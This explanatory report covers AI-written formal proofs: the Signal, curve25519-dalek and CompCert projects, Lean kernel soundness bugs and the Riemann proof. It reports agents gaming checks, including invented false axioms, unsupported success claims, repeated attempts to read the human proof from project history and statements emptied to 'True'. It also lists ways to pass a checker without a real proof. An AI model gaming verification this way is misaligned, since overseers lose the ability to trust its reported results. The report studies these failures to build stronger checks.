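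The project took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost and that Signal's earlier verification work sped up the analysis. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines" of proof, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 6.5 million. Press reports also state that the agents flagged only 1% of "the codebase" for human review. ETV Bharat's account suggests that this means the Lean code, in which case people would still have had about 65,000 lines to review.

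### What the Signal proof leaves out

DeepMind verified a small command-line binary linked with libsignal, not the Signal app or the whole library. The proofs cover setting up a session between two people and exchanging messages in it. They exclude key generation, and predictable keys would undo every other protection. A faulty change to Debian's version of OpenSSL once made keys guessable, as Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) note in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*.

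The proof also doesn't cover the low-level cryptographic routines, which it represents by contracts (statements of what each routine requires and returns) and assumptions. It wouldn't detect a tampered app that copies messages after decrypting them. The proof is about a binary built with libsignal, so it doesn't apply to another company's app, although ETV Bharat's headline extends the result to WhatsApp.

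The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified. To check that the specification was strong enough to exclude real flaws, the team put two long-repaired bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the altered program secure, because a prover can fail on correct code too. But two known bugs are a small test and can't show how many unknown kinds of flaw the specification would allow.

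### Encryption libraries

Sun and colleagues' system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for calculating with points on an elliptic curve. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model usage. Accounts that describe the project as a verification of Signal itself are wrong, because the library is a layer below the Signal protocol.

The calculations use whole numbers modulo a very large prime, *P* = 2<sup>255</sup> − 19, which gives the curve its name. No ordinary processor register can hold a number that large, so the library stores it in pieces. A typical requirement concerns the function that adds two such numbers:

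value(add(*a*, *b*)) = (value(*a*) + value(*b*)) mod *P*

Here "value" turns the stored pieces back into an ordinary number. People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and 48 axioms (statements accepted without proof). An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote everything between the contracts and that collection, including the specifications of internal steps, and Verus checked the result.

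Letting the agent write some of the specifications is less risky than it sounds, because Verus checks each module against the contracts of the modules it depends on. If the agent makes an internal statement too weak, the proof that relies on it fails. The public contracts stay fixed, so the agent can't satisfy them by proving something easier. During the run, the agent wrote one false internal statement and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample showed it was false.

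The agent's freedom caused more trouble in an earlier version of the system. After 52 hours, costing $1,452, that version reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proofs. A manual audit showed that 11 of these proofs depended on axioms the agent had invented, and that ten of those axioms were false. One axiom had no precondition and stated that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere. The prompt had forbidden both practices, but no program enforced those rules. An automatic check did enforce the rule against changing the specification, and the agent never bypassed it in 451 rounds.

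Sun and colleagues blame long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its growing record and drifted towards results it could fake. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it hadn't lacked the ability. The final system restarts sessions regularly and runs eight automatic checks, which reject, among other things, new axioms, altered specifications, broken neighbouring modules and attempts to recover the human proof from the project's history. Without these checks and the accompanying tools, Claude Fable 5 spent $1,117 on the task and claimed success with seven errors remaining. It also tried and failed 38 times to search the project's history.

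The human proof is public, so the model's training data may have included parts of it. But the two proofs are quite different. The agent's proof has 196 proof functions and the human proof has 235, and only 88 have the same name and file in both. The agent's proof also has fewer than half as many lines.

CryptoProver established that the code computes what the contracts state. This doesn't show that the contracts are adequate, that the cryptography is secure, or that an attacker can't learn a key by timing the calculations. It also doesn't complete DeepMind's proof, although the two projects cover neighbouring layers of the same software. CryptoProver's proof is about Rust source code and uses Verus, while DeepMind's is about machine code and uses Lean. To join them, someone would have to prove that the compiled arithmetic still meets its contracts, and that those contracts imply what DeepMind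 assumed.

CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes for $4.14. The code is small, and people wrote a formal version of the published standard, RFC 8439, beforehand. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

Microsoft has used a similar division of labour to verify its own encryption library, SymCrypt, in the campaigns by Ho and colleagues described above. Across all of these projects, agents are reported to have found only one error in production code, the range check that was off by one value.

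### A compiler moved from Rocq to Lean

The CompCert compiler already had a handwritten proof in Rocq. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild it in Lean, where newer proof agents and a large mathematics library could build on it. The agents had to rebuild the proof because Lean can't simply load one written in Rocq. One expert directed them in parallel for about six weeks. The parts they moved have 149,038 lines in Rocq, and the Lean version proves all 4,908 obligations the team recorded.

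The main theorem covers every C program *p* and every assembly program *a*:

compile(*p*) = OK(*a*) ⟹ every behaviour of *a* matches a permitted behaviour of *p*

The exception is a C program that does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. After that point, the compiled program may do anything. As with the original, users of the new version must trust the parser, assembler and linker. They must also trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime instead of Rocq's, and new unverified code that passes data between the Lean core and the older parser.

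The agents wrote the Lean definitions and theorem statements by translating the Rocq ones. Before any large-scale proof work began, reviewing agents compared the translation with the original and found that it had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, and the project had compiled without errors. If the review had come later, agents could have "proved" all 1,091 statements and built further work on them. Wang and colleagues completed 11 broad rounds of review before relying on the statements.

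Even so, no theorem establishes that the Lean statements match the Rocq ones, so the evidence for a match comes from review and testing. With optimisation switched on, the old and new compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs that the team compared. The specification functions that could be run gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs. This is strong evidence for a translation, because the original provides a correct answer for every test, but a team writing a new specification has no original to test against.

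Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. The agents solved hard design problems themselves, such as how to represent the infinite record of events from a program that never stops. Lean can't express such a record in the way that Rocq does. But the expert was still needed to decide to audit the statements before proving them, and to guide the agents through the most difficult remaining proofs.

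Wang and colleagues then tested whether the Lean version was easier for an agent to improve. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time with each version and asked it to make the compiler produce faster programs while keeping the correctness theorem proved. On 29 small test programs, the Lean result cut running time by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and the Rocq result cut it by 2.3%. The agent completed 106 builds in Lean and 40 in Rocq, so it could try more ideas in Lean. One run per version is too few to tell how much of the difference is due to Lean, and the percentages also include differences between the two compilers before the agent started. Both runs still ended with a faster compiler and an intact proof, so this is a practical example of an AI agent changing critical software while the theorem it must satisfy stays fixed.

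### Comparing the projects

| | libsignal (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | curve25519-dalek (Sun and colleagues) | CompCert core (Wang and colleagues) | SymCrypt (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the proof covers** | Security of two-person sessions, in machine code | Correct arithmetic, in Rust source | Compiled code keeps the meaning of the C program | Rust code follows the encryption standard |
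| **Source of the specification** | Experts working with AI, from published protocol research | Human contracts from an earlier proof | Agents' translation of the Rocq statements | Published standards, written in Lean by experts or agents |
| **Human work** | Specifications and review | Contracts, trusted library, choice and order of tasks | One expert for six weeks | Review of standards and main theorems |
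| **AI time and cost** | Four weeks for the whole project; cost undisclosed | 11.4 hours, $467 | Six weeks of parallel agents | A few dollars per line of Rust |
| **Taken on trust** | 26,000 lines of specification and processor model; cryptographic routines | Contracts, 48 axioms, Verus and Z3 | Language definitions, parser, assembler, linker, Lean | Formal standard, Aeneas's translation, hand-made models |
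| **Errors found** | No new vulnerabilities; two restored bugs detected | None in the executable code | 1,091 empty statements in the agents' own translation | One wrong range check |

Every target came with a good description of what it should do. Cryptography has published standards, and researchers had been verifying such code by hand for years. Ho and colleagues cite earlier proofs of the SHA-256 hash function and of ML-KEM, a newer method for exchanging keys. CompCert came with a complete set of theorem statements. These projects show that agents can do most of the proving once the requirement is clear, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary business software, where the requirement may exist only in the maintainers' heads. In the SWE-PROOF tests described earlier, the specifications that an agent wrote for itself were often incomplete.

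Writing specifications is hard even with a good standard to work from. DeepMind's team had detailed public documents and years of research on Signal to draw on, and still spent most of its effort on specifications. The team said that writing them against real code had been "a stress test for the literature".

These projects found few bugs because experts had already examined the code for years and, in CompCert's case, proved it correct. Verification would probably find more bugs in software that has had less scrutiny, as it did in seL4 when that was newly written, but such software is also less likely to have a specification. The agents themselves made most of the errors found in these projects, and in two of the four projects the proof tools accepted the faulty work before an audit caught it.

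### How much human work did the agents save?

AI probably saved a great deal of expert effort on Kohli and Chaudhuri's project, but the published comparisons don't measure the saving well. Kohli and Chaudhuri estimate that a task like theirs historically takes expert teams years. Tom's Hardware compares the project with twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, but those figures are person-years, not calendar years.

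Sun and colleagues compare their 11.4 hours with the five months that three people spent on the earlier proof of curve25519-dalek. If all three worked full time, that is 15 person-months. The researchers warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because they started timing only after people had supplied the contracts, the trusted library, the division into tasks and the order of the proofs. The $467 also excludes their own earlier campaign, which cost three times as much and taught them which checks they needed. They had tuned the system on this library, and chose it partly because a human proof was available for comparison, so unfamiliar code might cost more.

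AI agents ported CompCert to Lean with six weeks of one expert's time. Leroy reported 3 person-years for the first version of CompCert, which was a much smaller compiler, but he had to invent the compiler, the theorems and the method of proof, all of which the agents were given. It would be fairer to compare the agents' work with that of a team of people porting CompCert to Lean by hand.

The cost per line gives another rough check. If a person-year costs $150,000, the 20 person-years of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C come to about $345 per line. Ho and colleagues report a few dollars per line for SymCrypt, roughly a hundredth as much. Part of that difference has nothing to do with AI, because Rust is easier to verify than C and the seL4 figure includes reusable tools and libraries of a kind that later projects no longer have to build from scratch. Excluding those tools and libraries lowers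 the seL4 figure to about $190 per line. If the SymCrypt figure covers only the use of the models, adding the experts' time would also narrow the gap. The saving would still be large, unless those experts spent far longer on specifications and review than one would expect from the agents' bills.

None of these figures includes repairing the proofs when the software changes. According to slides from Lean (2026), whole-program proofs that relied on the solver Z3 used to be so brittle that minor edits to the code broke them. CryptoProver's proofs also rely on Z3, through Verus, and Sun and colleagues consider it an open question whether these proofs will remain maintainable as the library evolves. This may matter little if agents can repair proofs as cheaply as they write them. To find out, someone would have to maintain a verified library through a year or two of ordinary changes and record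 the cost.

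## Can a proof checker be trusted when an AI system writes the proof?

All the results so far depend on a program that accepted a proof. Nobody will read the millions of lines behind the Signal result, so anyone who relies on it has to rely on the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, where the author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof, from possibly malicious ones, where the author may be trying to mislead. Checking a possibly malicious attempt takes extra precautions.

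A proof written by an AI agent needs those precautions even if the agent does not want to deceive anyone. An agent that revises its work until the checker accepts it will usually end with a valid proof, but a gap in the checker could also let it stop at an invalid one.

### How a kernel accepts a proof

Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of that statement as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. For example, a proof of "if *P*, then *Q*" is a function *f* that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. Given a proof *p* of *P*, the kernel reasons as follows:

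*f* : *P* → *Q* and *p* : *P* ⟹ *f*(*p*) : *Q*

If the agent supplies a proof of some other statement in place of *p*, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. A long proof consists of a very large number of steps checked in this way.

Two types can look different and still be equal, so the kernel also has to calculate. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, it evaluates the left side and finds the same number on both sides. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel's jobs also include checking inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel generates the rule for reasoning about an inductive type from its definition. For the natural numbers, this rule is ordinary mathematical induction. The rules for complicated inductive types are intricate, and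 some of the bugs described below were in the code that handles them.

One type, called False, has no members. Anything follows from a proof of False, so a kernel that accepts one can be made to accept any statement. People who search for soundness bugs therefore try to prove False.

A kernel with no bugs could still be unsound if its logic were inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* restates the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (a kind of very large infinite set) is consistent. Set theorists have studied such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, so programming errors are a much more likely cause of unsoundness.

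### Ways to pass without a proof

The simplest way to get a Lean file to compile without proving its theorem is to leave a step out. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, which is convenient during development, and compiles the file with a warning.

An agent can also assume what it was supposed to prove by declaring it an axiom, as the early version of CryptoProver did. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and "sorry" also appears in the list. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to use only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick a member from any non-empty type. The third makes related objects equal once they have been grouped into classes.

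The agent can prove a different theorem from the one requested without changing the theorem's text, as Lwin (2026) shows in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. Lean's mathematics library defines the greatest element of a set as a member that is at least as large as every other member. If an agent introduces its own definition under the same name and drops the second condition, it can prove that 2 is the greatest element of {1, 2, 3}.

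Lean files can also contain metaprograms, which are programs, such as tactics, that run while Lean compiles the file. A malicious metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, so it can tamper with Lean's record of what has been proved. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, which describes a checking script, lists such tampering among the exploits the script guards against. After such tampering, a list of axioms printed by the same process is no longer reliable.

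The last way is to exploit a soundness bug. The agents in the projects described earlier did not need one, because inventing an axiom or weakening a goal was easier. Soundness bugs matter more as people block those easier methods.

### A procedure for untrusted proofs

Lean's developers recommend checking possibly dishonest proofs with a program called Comparator, which deals with most of these tricks. Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* reproduces its instructions. The procedure goes roughly like this:

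1. A person writes a challenge file that contains the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The agent can't change either.
2. The agent submits a solution file. Comparator compiles it in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can read and alter.
3. An export tool writes out the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data, which contains no code to run.
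4. Comparator checks that the exported theorem matches the challenge and uses only the permitted axioms. It then gives the proof to a kernel in a separate process, where the agent's code has never run.

A cautious user also gives the exported data to a second kernel. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. According to Comparator's instructions, nobody has yet independently tested how well it resists malicious input.

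A benchmark score can depend on the standard for accepting a proof. With Lwin's framework, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in a software-verification test under the benchmark's own rules, but only 88 if the proofs could use only the three standard axioms. The agent hadn't necessarily cheated on the other 12, because some of the projects' existing lemmas already relied on unfinished proofs or on trusting the compiler. But a claim that depends on such a lemma is weaker than the score suggests.

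Lwin also has a second agent review every proof that passes. This reviewer compiles the proof again and looks for weakened statements and redefined names, without seeing how the first agent worked. The framework accepts a proof only if the checker and the reviewer approved exactly the same file. Otherwise an agent could pass the checks with one file and deliver another.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

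In July 2026, both kernels accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Refuting the conjecture would require showing that some number never reaches 1.

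The Lean team described what happened in a postmortem, which a user of the discussion site Tildes quotes at length (skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the conjecture. The disproof had no unfinished steps, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and the team released new versions of Lean.

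The disproof passed because each kernel lacked a different check. To process inductive types nested inside one another, the official kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a type had a "phantom" parameter, one that its parts never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked that the value supplied for it had the right type. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source files does check this, so only a metaprogram that sent its definition straight to the kernel could avoid the check.

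Nanoda did check that value, but when a proof extracted a component from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name the proof gave for the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug separately, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean bug came to light. The old version of nanoda accepted the expression in Kumar's disproof that the official kernel never inspected.

Kumar believes the two bugs were found so close together by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggests that models had become good enough to find bugs of this kind, so discoveries were likely to cluster.

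The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that Comparator would not have stopped such a proof by itself, because the bug was in the kernel that Comparator uses. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

The false proof was easier to catch because its claim was so surprising. A disproof of a famous conjecture that had been open for nearly a century was bound to attract experts, who had good reason to suspect the checker. A false proof that a file-reading routine never crashes would have looked like an ordinary success and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

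### Other searches for soundness bugs

Researchers had already used AI to look for such bugs. In March 2026, searches with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The two searches had unequal help from experts, so the results don't show that Lean was safer. Four months later, people working with AI models found soundness bugs in Lean too. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic commenting on the Collatz case, points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

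The first of the Lean bugs became known a few days before the Collatz disproof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug too could lead to a proof of False, but only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof by more direct means, and the bug did not affect Comparator users.

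Developers then went through the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 changes to it, including the two July fixes. Five of the 12 fixed definite soundness problems, and two of those problems could let a false proof past Comparator unless the user also ran a separate checker such as nanoda. Most of the other changes added checks as a precaution. Five soundness problems in one summer was worrying for anyone who had relied on a single kernel, but the changes made the August version much harder to fool than the July one.

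In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of problem. Lean can establish some facts by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel evaluate them. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition when given an extremely large position in the text. The researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a file short enough to fit in a screenshot. They had found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

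The kernel wasn't at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code carries an extra axiom that records this trust in the compiler, and the false theorem's list of axioms included it. Anyone who permitted only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and a contributor corrected the remaining mismatch five days after it.

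### What a second checker adds

The usual argument for a second checker is that two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts it this way for Lean, whose kernel exists in versions written in several programming languages. Suppose each of two kernels, *A* and *B*, wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is:

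P(*A* and *B* accept) = P(*A* accepts) × P(*B* accepts, given that *A* did)

If their errors are independent, the second factor is also one in a million, and the result is one in a million million. But if *B* also accepts a tenth of the bad proofs that *A* accepts, the result is one in ten million, only ten times better than *A* alone. If *B* contains a copy of the faulty part of *A*, the second check adds no protection against that fault.

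Developers fairly often copy from existing checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a checker that began as a copy of nanoda, and lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug from the official kernel. Separately written checkers can also fail in the same place, because some parts of Lean's logic are hard to implement. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, runs checkers on collections of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, nine of its 36 entries wrongly accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine accepted the same one. The six include two pairs of closely related entries, so about four separate programs share the gap. The Arena's tests are deliberately hard, so they are weak evidence about errors on ordinary proofs, but an author looking for a gap would try similar cases.

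AI may create another kind of dependence. One of the six, a kernel described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, was written entirely by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The description calls the kernel "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two invalid proofs. If the same AI model wrote both a proof and the kernel that checked it, the model's misunderstandings could appear in both.

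A more basic problem with multiplying the error rates is that it treats bad proofs as random, when an author chooses what to submit. The two flaws in the Collatz case were unrelated, which is when multiplying seems justified, yet one proof passed both kernels by combining them. An author who can read the source code of both kernels, or test proofs on them repeatedly, can look for such combinations.

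The risk of accepting a false proof depends on how likely each kernel is to have a flaw that the author can find and use. If that chance is 10% for each kernel and independent between them, there is a 1% chance that two kernels both have such a flaw, and a 0.1% chance that three do. The author must also be able to combine the flaws in one proof, which lowers the risk further. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a second kernel is still worth running, since it might cut the risk by a factor of ten or more, though not by a factor of a million.

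### Making checkers harder to fool

Checking a proof with more kernels helps if they are independent and up to date, and it takes little computing time. The Lean Kernel Arena estimates that the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Lean's whole mathematics library, nanoda takes 16, and several newer programs take less than two. Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers in February, and by late November the Arena had 36 entries, though some are variants of the same program.

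A stronger answer is to prove that a checker is sound. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. A soundness proof rules out a whole class of programming errors, including ones nobody has thought of. People still have to check this proof with another checker, but it is a single fixed, public proof that they can check with every available kernel. That is easier than defending an unverified kernel against every future submission.

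Verified checkers still rely on a processor and usually a compiler, either of which could be faulty. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also implies that Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so a proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem has to assume something Lean can't prove. Verified checkers may also cover less of Lean. Con-leche and con-ron accepted none of the Arena's invalid proofs, but each declined to judge three of them and six of the 150 valid ones. Declining is the safe way to fail, since it can leave a valid proof unconfirmed but doesn't endorse a false one.

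A sponsor could also offer a bounty to anyone who produces a proof of False. Claims would be easy to judge because the kernel either accepts the proof or doesn't, and the bounty would encourage people to report a bug instead of keeping or selling it. However, an unclaimed bounty is good evidence that the kernel is sound only if skilled people have seriously tried to win it. An attacker might also value a false proof about a bank's software far more than the prize.

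The developers can also use AI models to find the bugs first. They have some advantages that defenders of ordinary software lack. A kernel is small and has one clear job, and its developers can run the strongest available models on it before every release. The quick repairs of 2026 are also encouraging. But a later change can introduce a new flaw, and an attacker needs to find only one before the developers do.

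Owners of important proofs can limit the damage from a kernel bug by keeping the exported data and checking it again whenever a kernel is corrected. A proof that relied on the Collatz bug would then have failed as soon as the owner installed the new version, but people would have relied on a false result until then.

### A proof that nobody can read

In November 2026 these checkers faced their largest public test. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic had also produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines according to Trail of Bits, but mathematicians already had a readable proof of that theorem by Andrew Wiles. Alpöge's proof had no readable version to compare it with. Anthropic had also gone public on the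 stock market the day before, which gave sceptics a reason to wonder about the timing, but neither the timing nor the lack of a readable version affects a formal check.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely connected to the distribution of the primes. It can be written in one line:

ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ⟹ Re(*s*) = 1/2

Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. The Riemann proof is an unusually good case for a checker because this statement is so short. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already contained the statement and the definition of ζ, so people could settle what Alpöge had to prove without reading his work. The Signal proof depends on a far longer specification and a processor model.

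On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the theorem statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement. They ran several checkers, including the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, on an exported copy so that no code in the original files could interfere. According to the joint statement, only con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs of soundness. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* wrongly extends this guarantee to nanoda, which also accepted the proof.

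Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the checks, which *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) summarises. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and two comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems matched their intended statements. Lean4lean accepted every module, but its agreement is weaker evidence because it shares code with the official kernel. ENTER.CO adds that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. An independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported file. The checkers read only that file, so people needed to know that it came from the published source.

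On 22 November two further checks were still running. In one of them, the official kernel, which had already accepted each module separately, was making a second pass over the full export. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

These checks make a mistake very unlikely. A false proof would have had to pass several kernels written by different people, including two with proofs of soundness, without adding an axiom or changing the statement. The Collatz disproof passed two unverified kernels, one of them out of date, so the evidence for the Riemann proof is much stronger. It still depends on the soundness proofs, the tools that ran them and the consistency of Lean's logic.

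Mathematicians can't learn from the checks why the hypothesis is true. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that someone who has worked through an ordinary paper should come away with a deep understanding of the result, which he didn't yet have here. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but noted that no human fully understood the proof. This is a serious loss for mathematicians, who hope to use the ideas in a proof elsewhere. It matters less for a verified encryption library, whose users mainly need the theorem to be true.

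The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to Techno-Science, the rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

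## Does the proved statement cover what people need?

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a stated requirement, but not that the requirement is the one people had in mind. Even a program that sorts a list takes some care to specify. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects getting the requirement right to become the main difficulty once AI has made proofs easy to produce.

### Specifying a sorting program

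The obvious requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, with no value larger than the next. The program described earlier that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. Tests can have the same gap. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives an example of a test that runs a sorting program on thousands of random lists and checks only that each output is in order, so the empty-list program would pass every time.

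Suppose the author adds that the output must contain the same values as the input. A program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] still passes, because both lists contain the values 1 and 3 and no others. The author has to require each value to appear the same number of times:

count(*v*, output) = count(*v*, input) for every value *v*

When a program sorts whole numbers, only one output meets both conditions: it is in order, and it contains each number as many times as the input does. Sorting records can require a third condition. If a hospital sorts its patients by urgency, the first two conditions don't determine whether equally urgent patients stay in order of arrival.

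The conditions also concern only the result and not how the program gets it. Each requirement in this table includes the ones above it:

| Requirement | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list every time |
| It contains the same values as the input | Drops repeated values |
| It contains each value the same number of times | Tries every possible ordering until one is right |
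| The program finishes within a time limit | Takes so much memory that other programs fail |
| The program stays within a memory limit | Sends a copy of the list to a stranger |

A list of 20 different values has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings, so a program that tries a billion of them a second could need 77 years. The author can close each gap by adding a requirement, but has to think of the requirement first, which is much harder for a web browser than for a sorting program.

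### The machine as part of the statement

The trusted base includes whatever runs the program. A theorem that spelled out those assumptions would look roughly like this:

the preconditions hold, *and* the compiler and runtime work as assumed, *and* the hardware behaves as modelled ⟹ the program meets its specification

The runtime is the supporting code that a program calls while it runs, for example to get memory. If any assumption on the left is false, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees anything about the program. An example is a proof of the faulty midpoint formula that assumes unlimited integers.

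Hardware faults violate the last assumption. A computer stores the number 1 as 00000001. If a failing memory chip flips the second bit from the left, the number becomes 65, and the correctly sorted list [1, 2, 3] becomes [65, 2, 3]. Attackers can sometimes cause such errors. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

Engineers can include some faults in the model. If a program keeps three copies of each value and takes a majority vote, they could prove that it works as long as at most one copy is damaged. This proof doesn't assume perfect hardware, but it still depends on that limit on damage.

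### lean-zip

The compression library lean-zip is a good test of what a proof covers, because AI agents built and verified it and another AI agent then attacked it. It is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C compression library. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes the experiment, run by his colleague Kim Morrison, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Morrison used a version of Claude that had no special training or tools for proving theorems, and gave it very little guidance.

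The work had four steps. The AI wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. It ran zlib's existing tests, which the new version passed. It then stated and proved the main properties as theorems. Finally, it began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one, which was still unfinished in February 2026. The main theorem covers every compression level and comes to this:

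size(*data*) < 2<sup>30</sup> bytes ⟹ decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

In other words, any data smaller than a gigabyte comes back unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. De Moura explains the limit as a by-product of the proof. Lean has to check that a function finishes, and one way to guarantee this is to give the function a maximum number of steps, known as fuel. The AI chose a maximum large enough for a gigabyte. De Moura expected such limits to disappear as the tools improved, and by June, slides from Lean showed a version of the theorem in which the caller sets the limit.

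In *Lean*, a talk given in March, de Moura (2026) summed up the project as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This goes further than the theorem does. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, which doesn't require the compressor's output to be smaller than its input or readable by other programs. Evidence for those properties has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests that lean-zip passed.

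The theorem covers the decompressor only when its input came from lean-zip's own compressor. For security, this is a bigger omission, because an attacker would send a malformed file that no compressor produced.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer gave such files to lean-zip in the spring of 2026. The programmer had a Claude agent attack the library over a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The programmer also removed an alternative path that called the original C library.

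The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including the decompressor and the code that opens ZIP archives. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on past zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory flaw in the library's Lean code, but it found a flaw in the Lean runtime and another in the part of lean-zip that nobody had verified.

The runtime flaw was an integer overflow of the same general kind as in the midpoint example. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + *n* bytes of memory, since it needs 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, the sum wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>. If *n* is the largest possible value, the runtime requests this much:

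24 + (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) mod 2<sup>64</sup> = 23 bytes

The program then reads data into a space far too small for it and can overwrite adjacent memory. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the overflow, which affected every version of Lean up to that point. A fix was pending when the post appeared.

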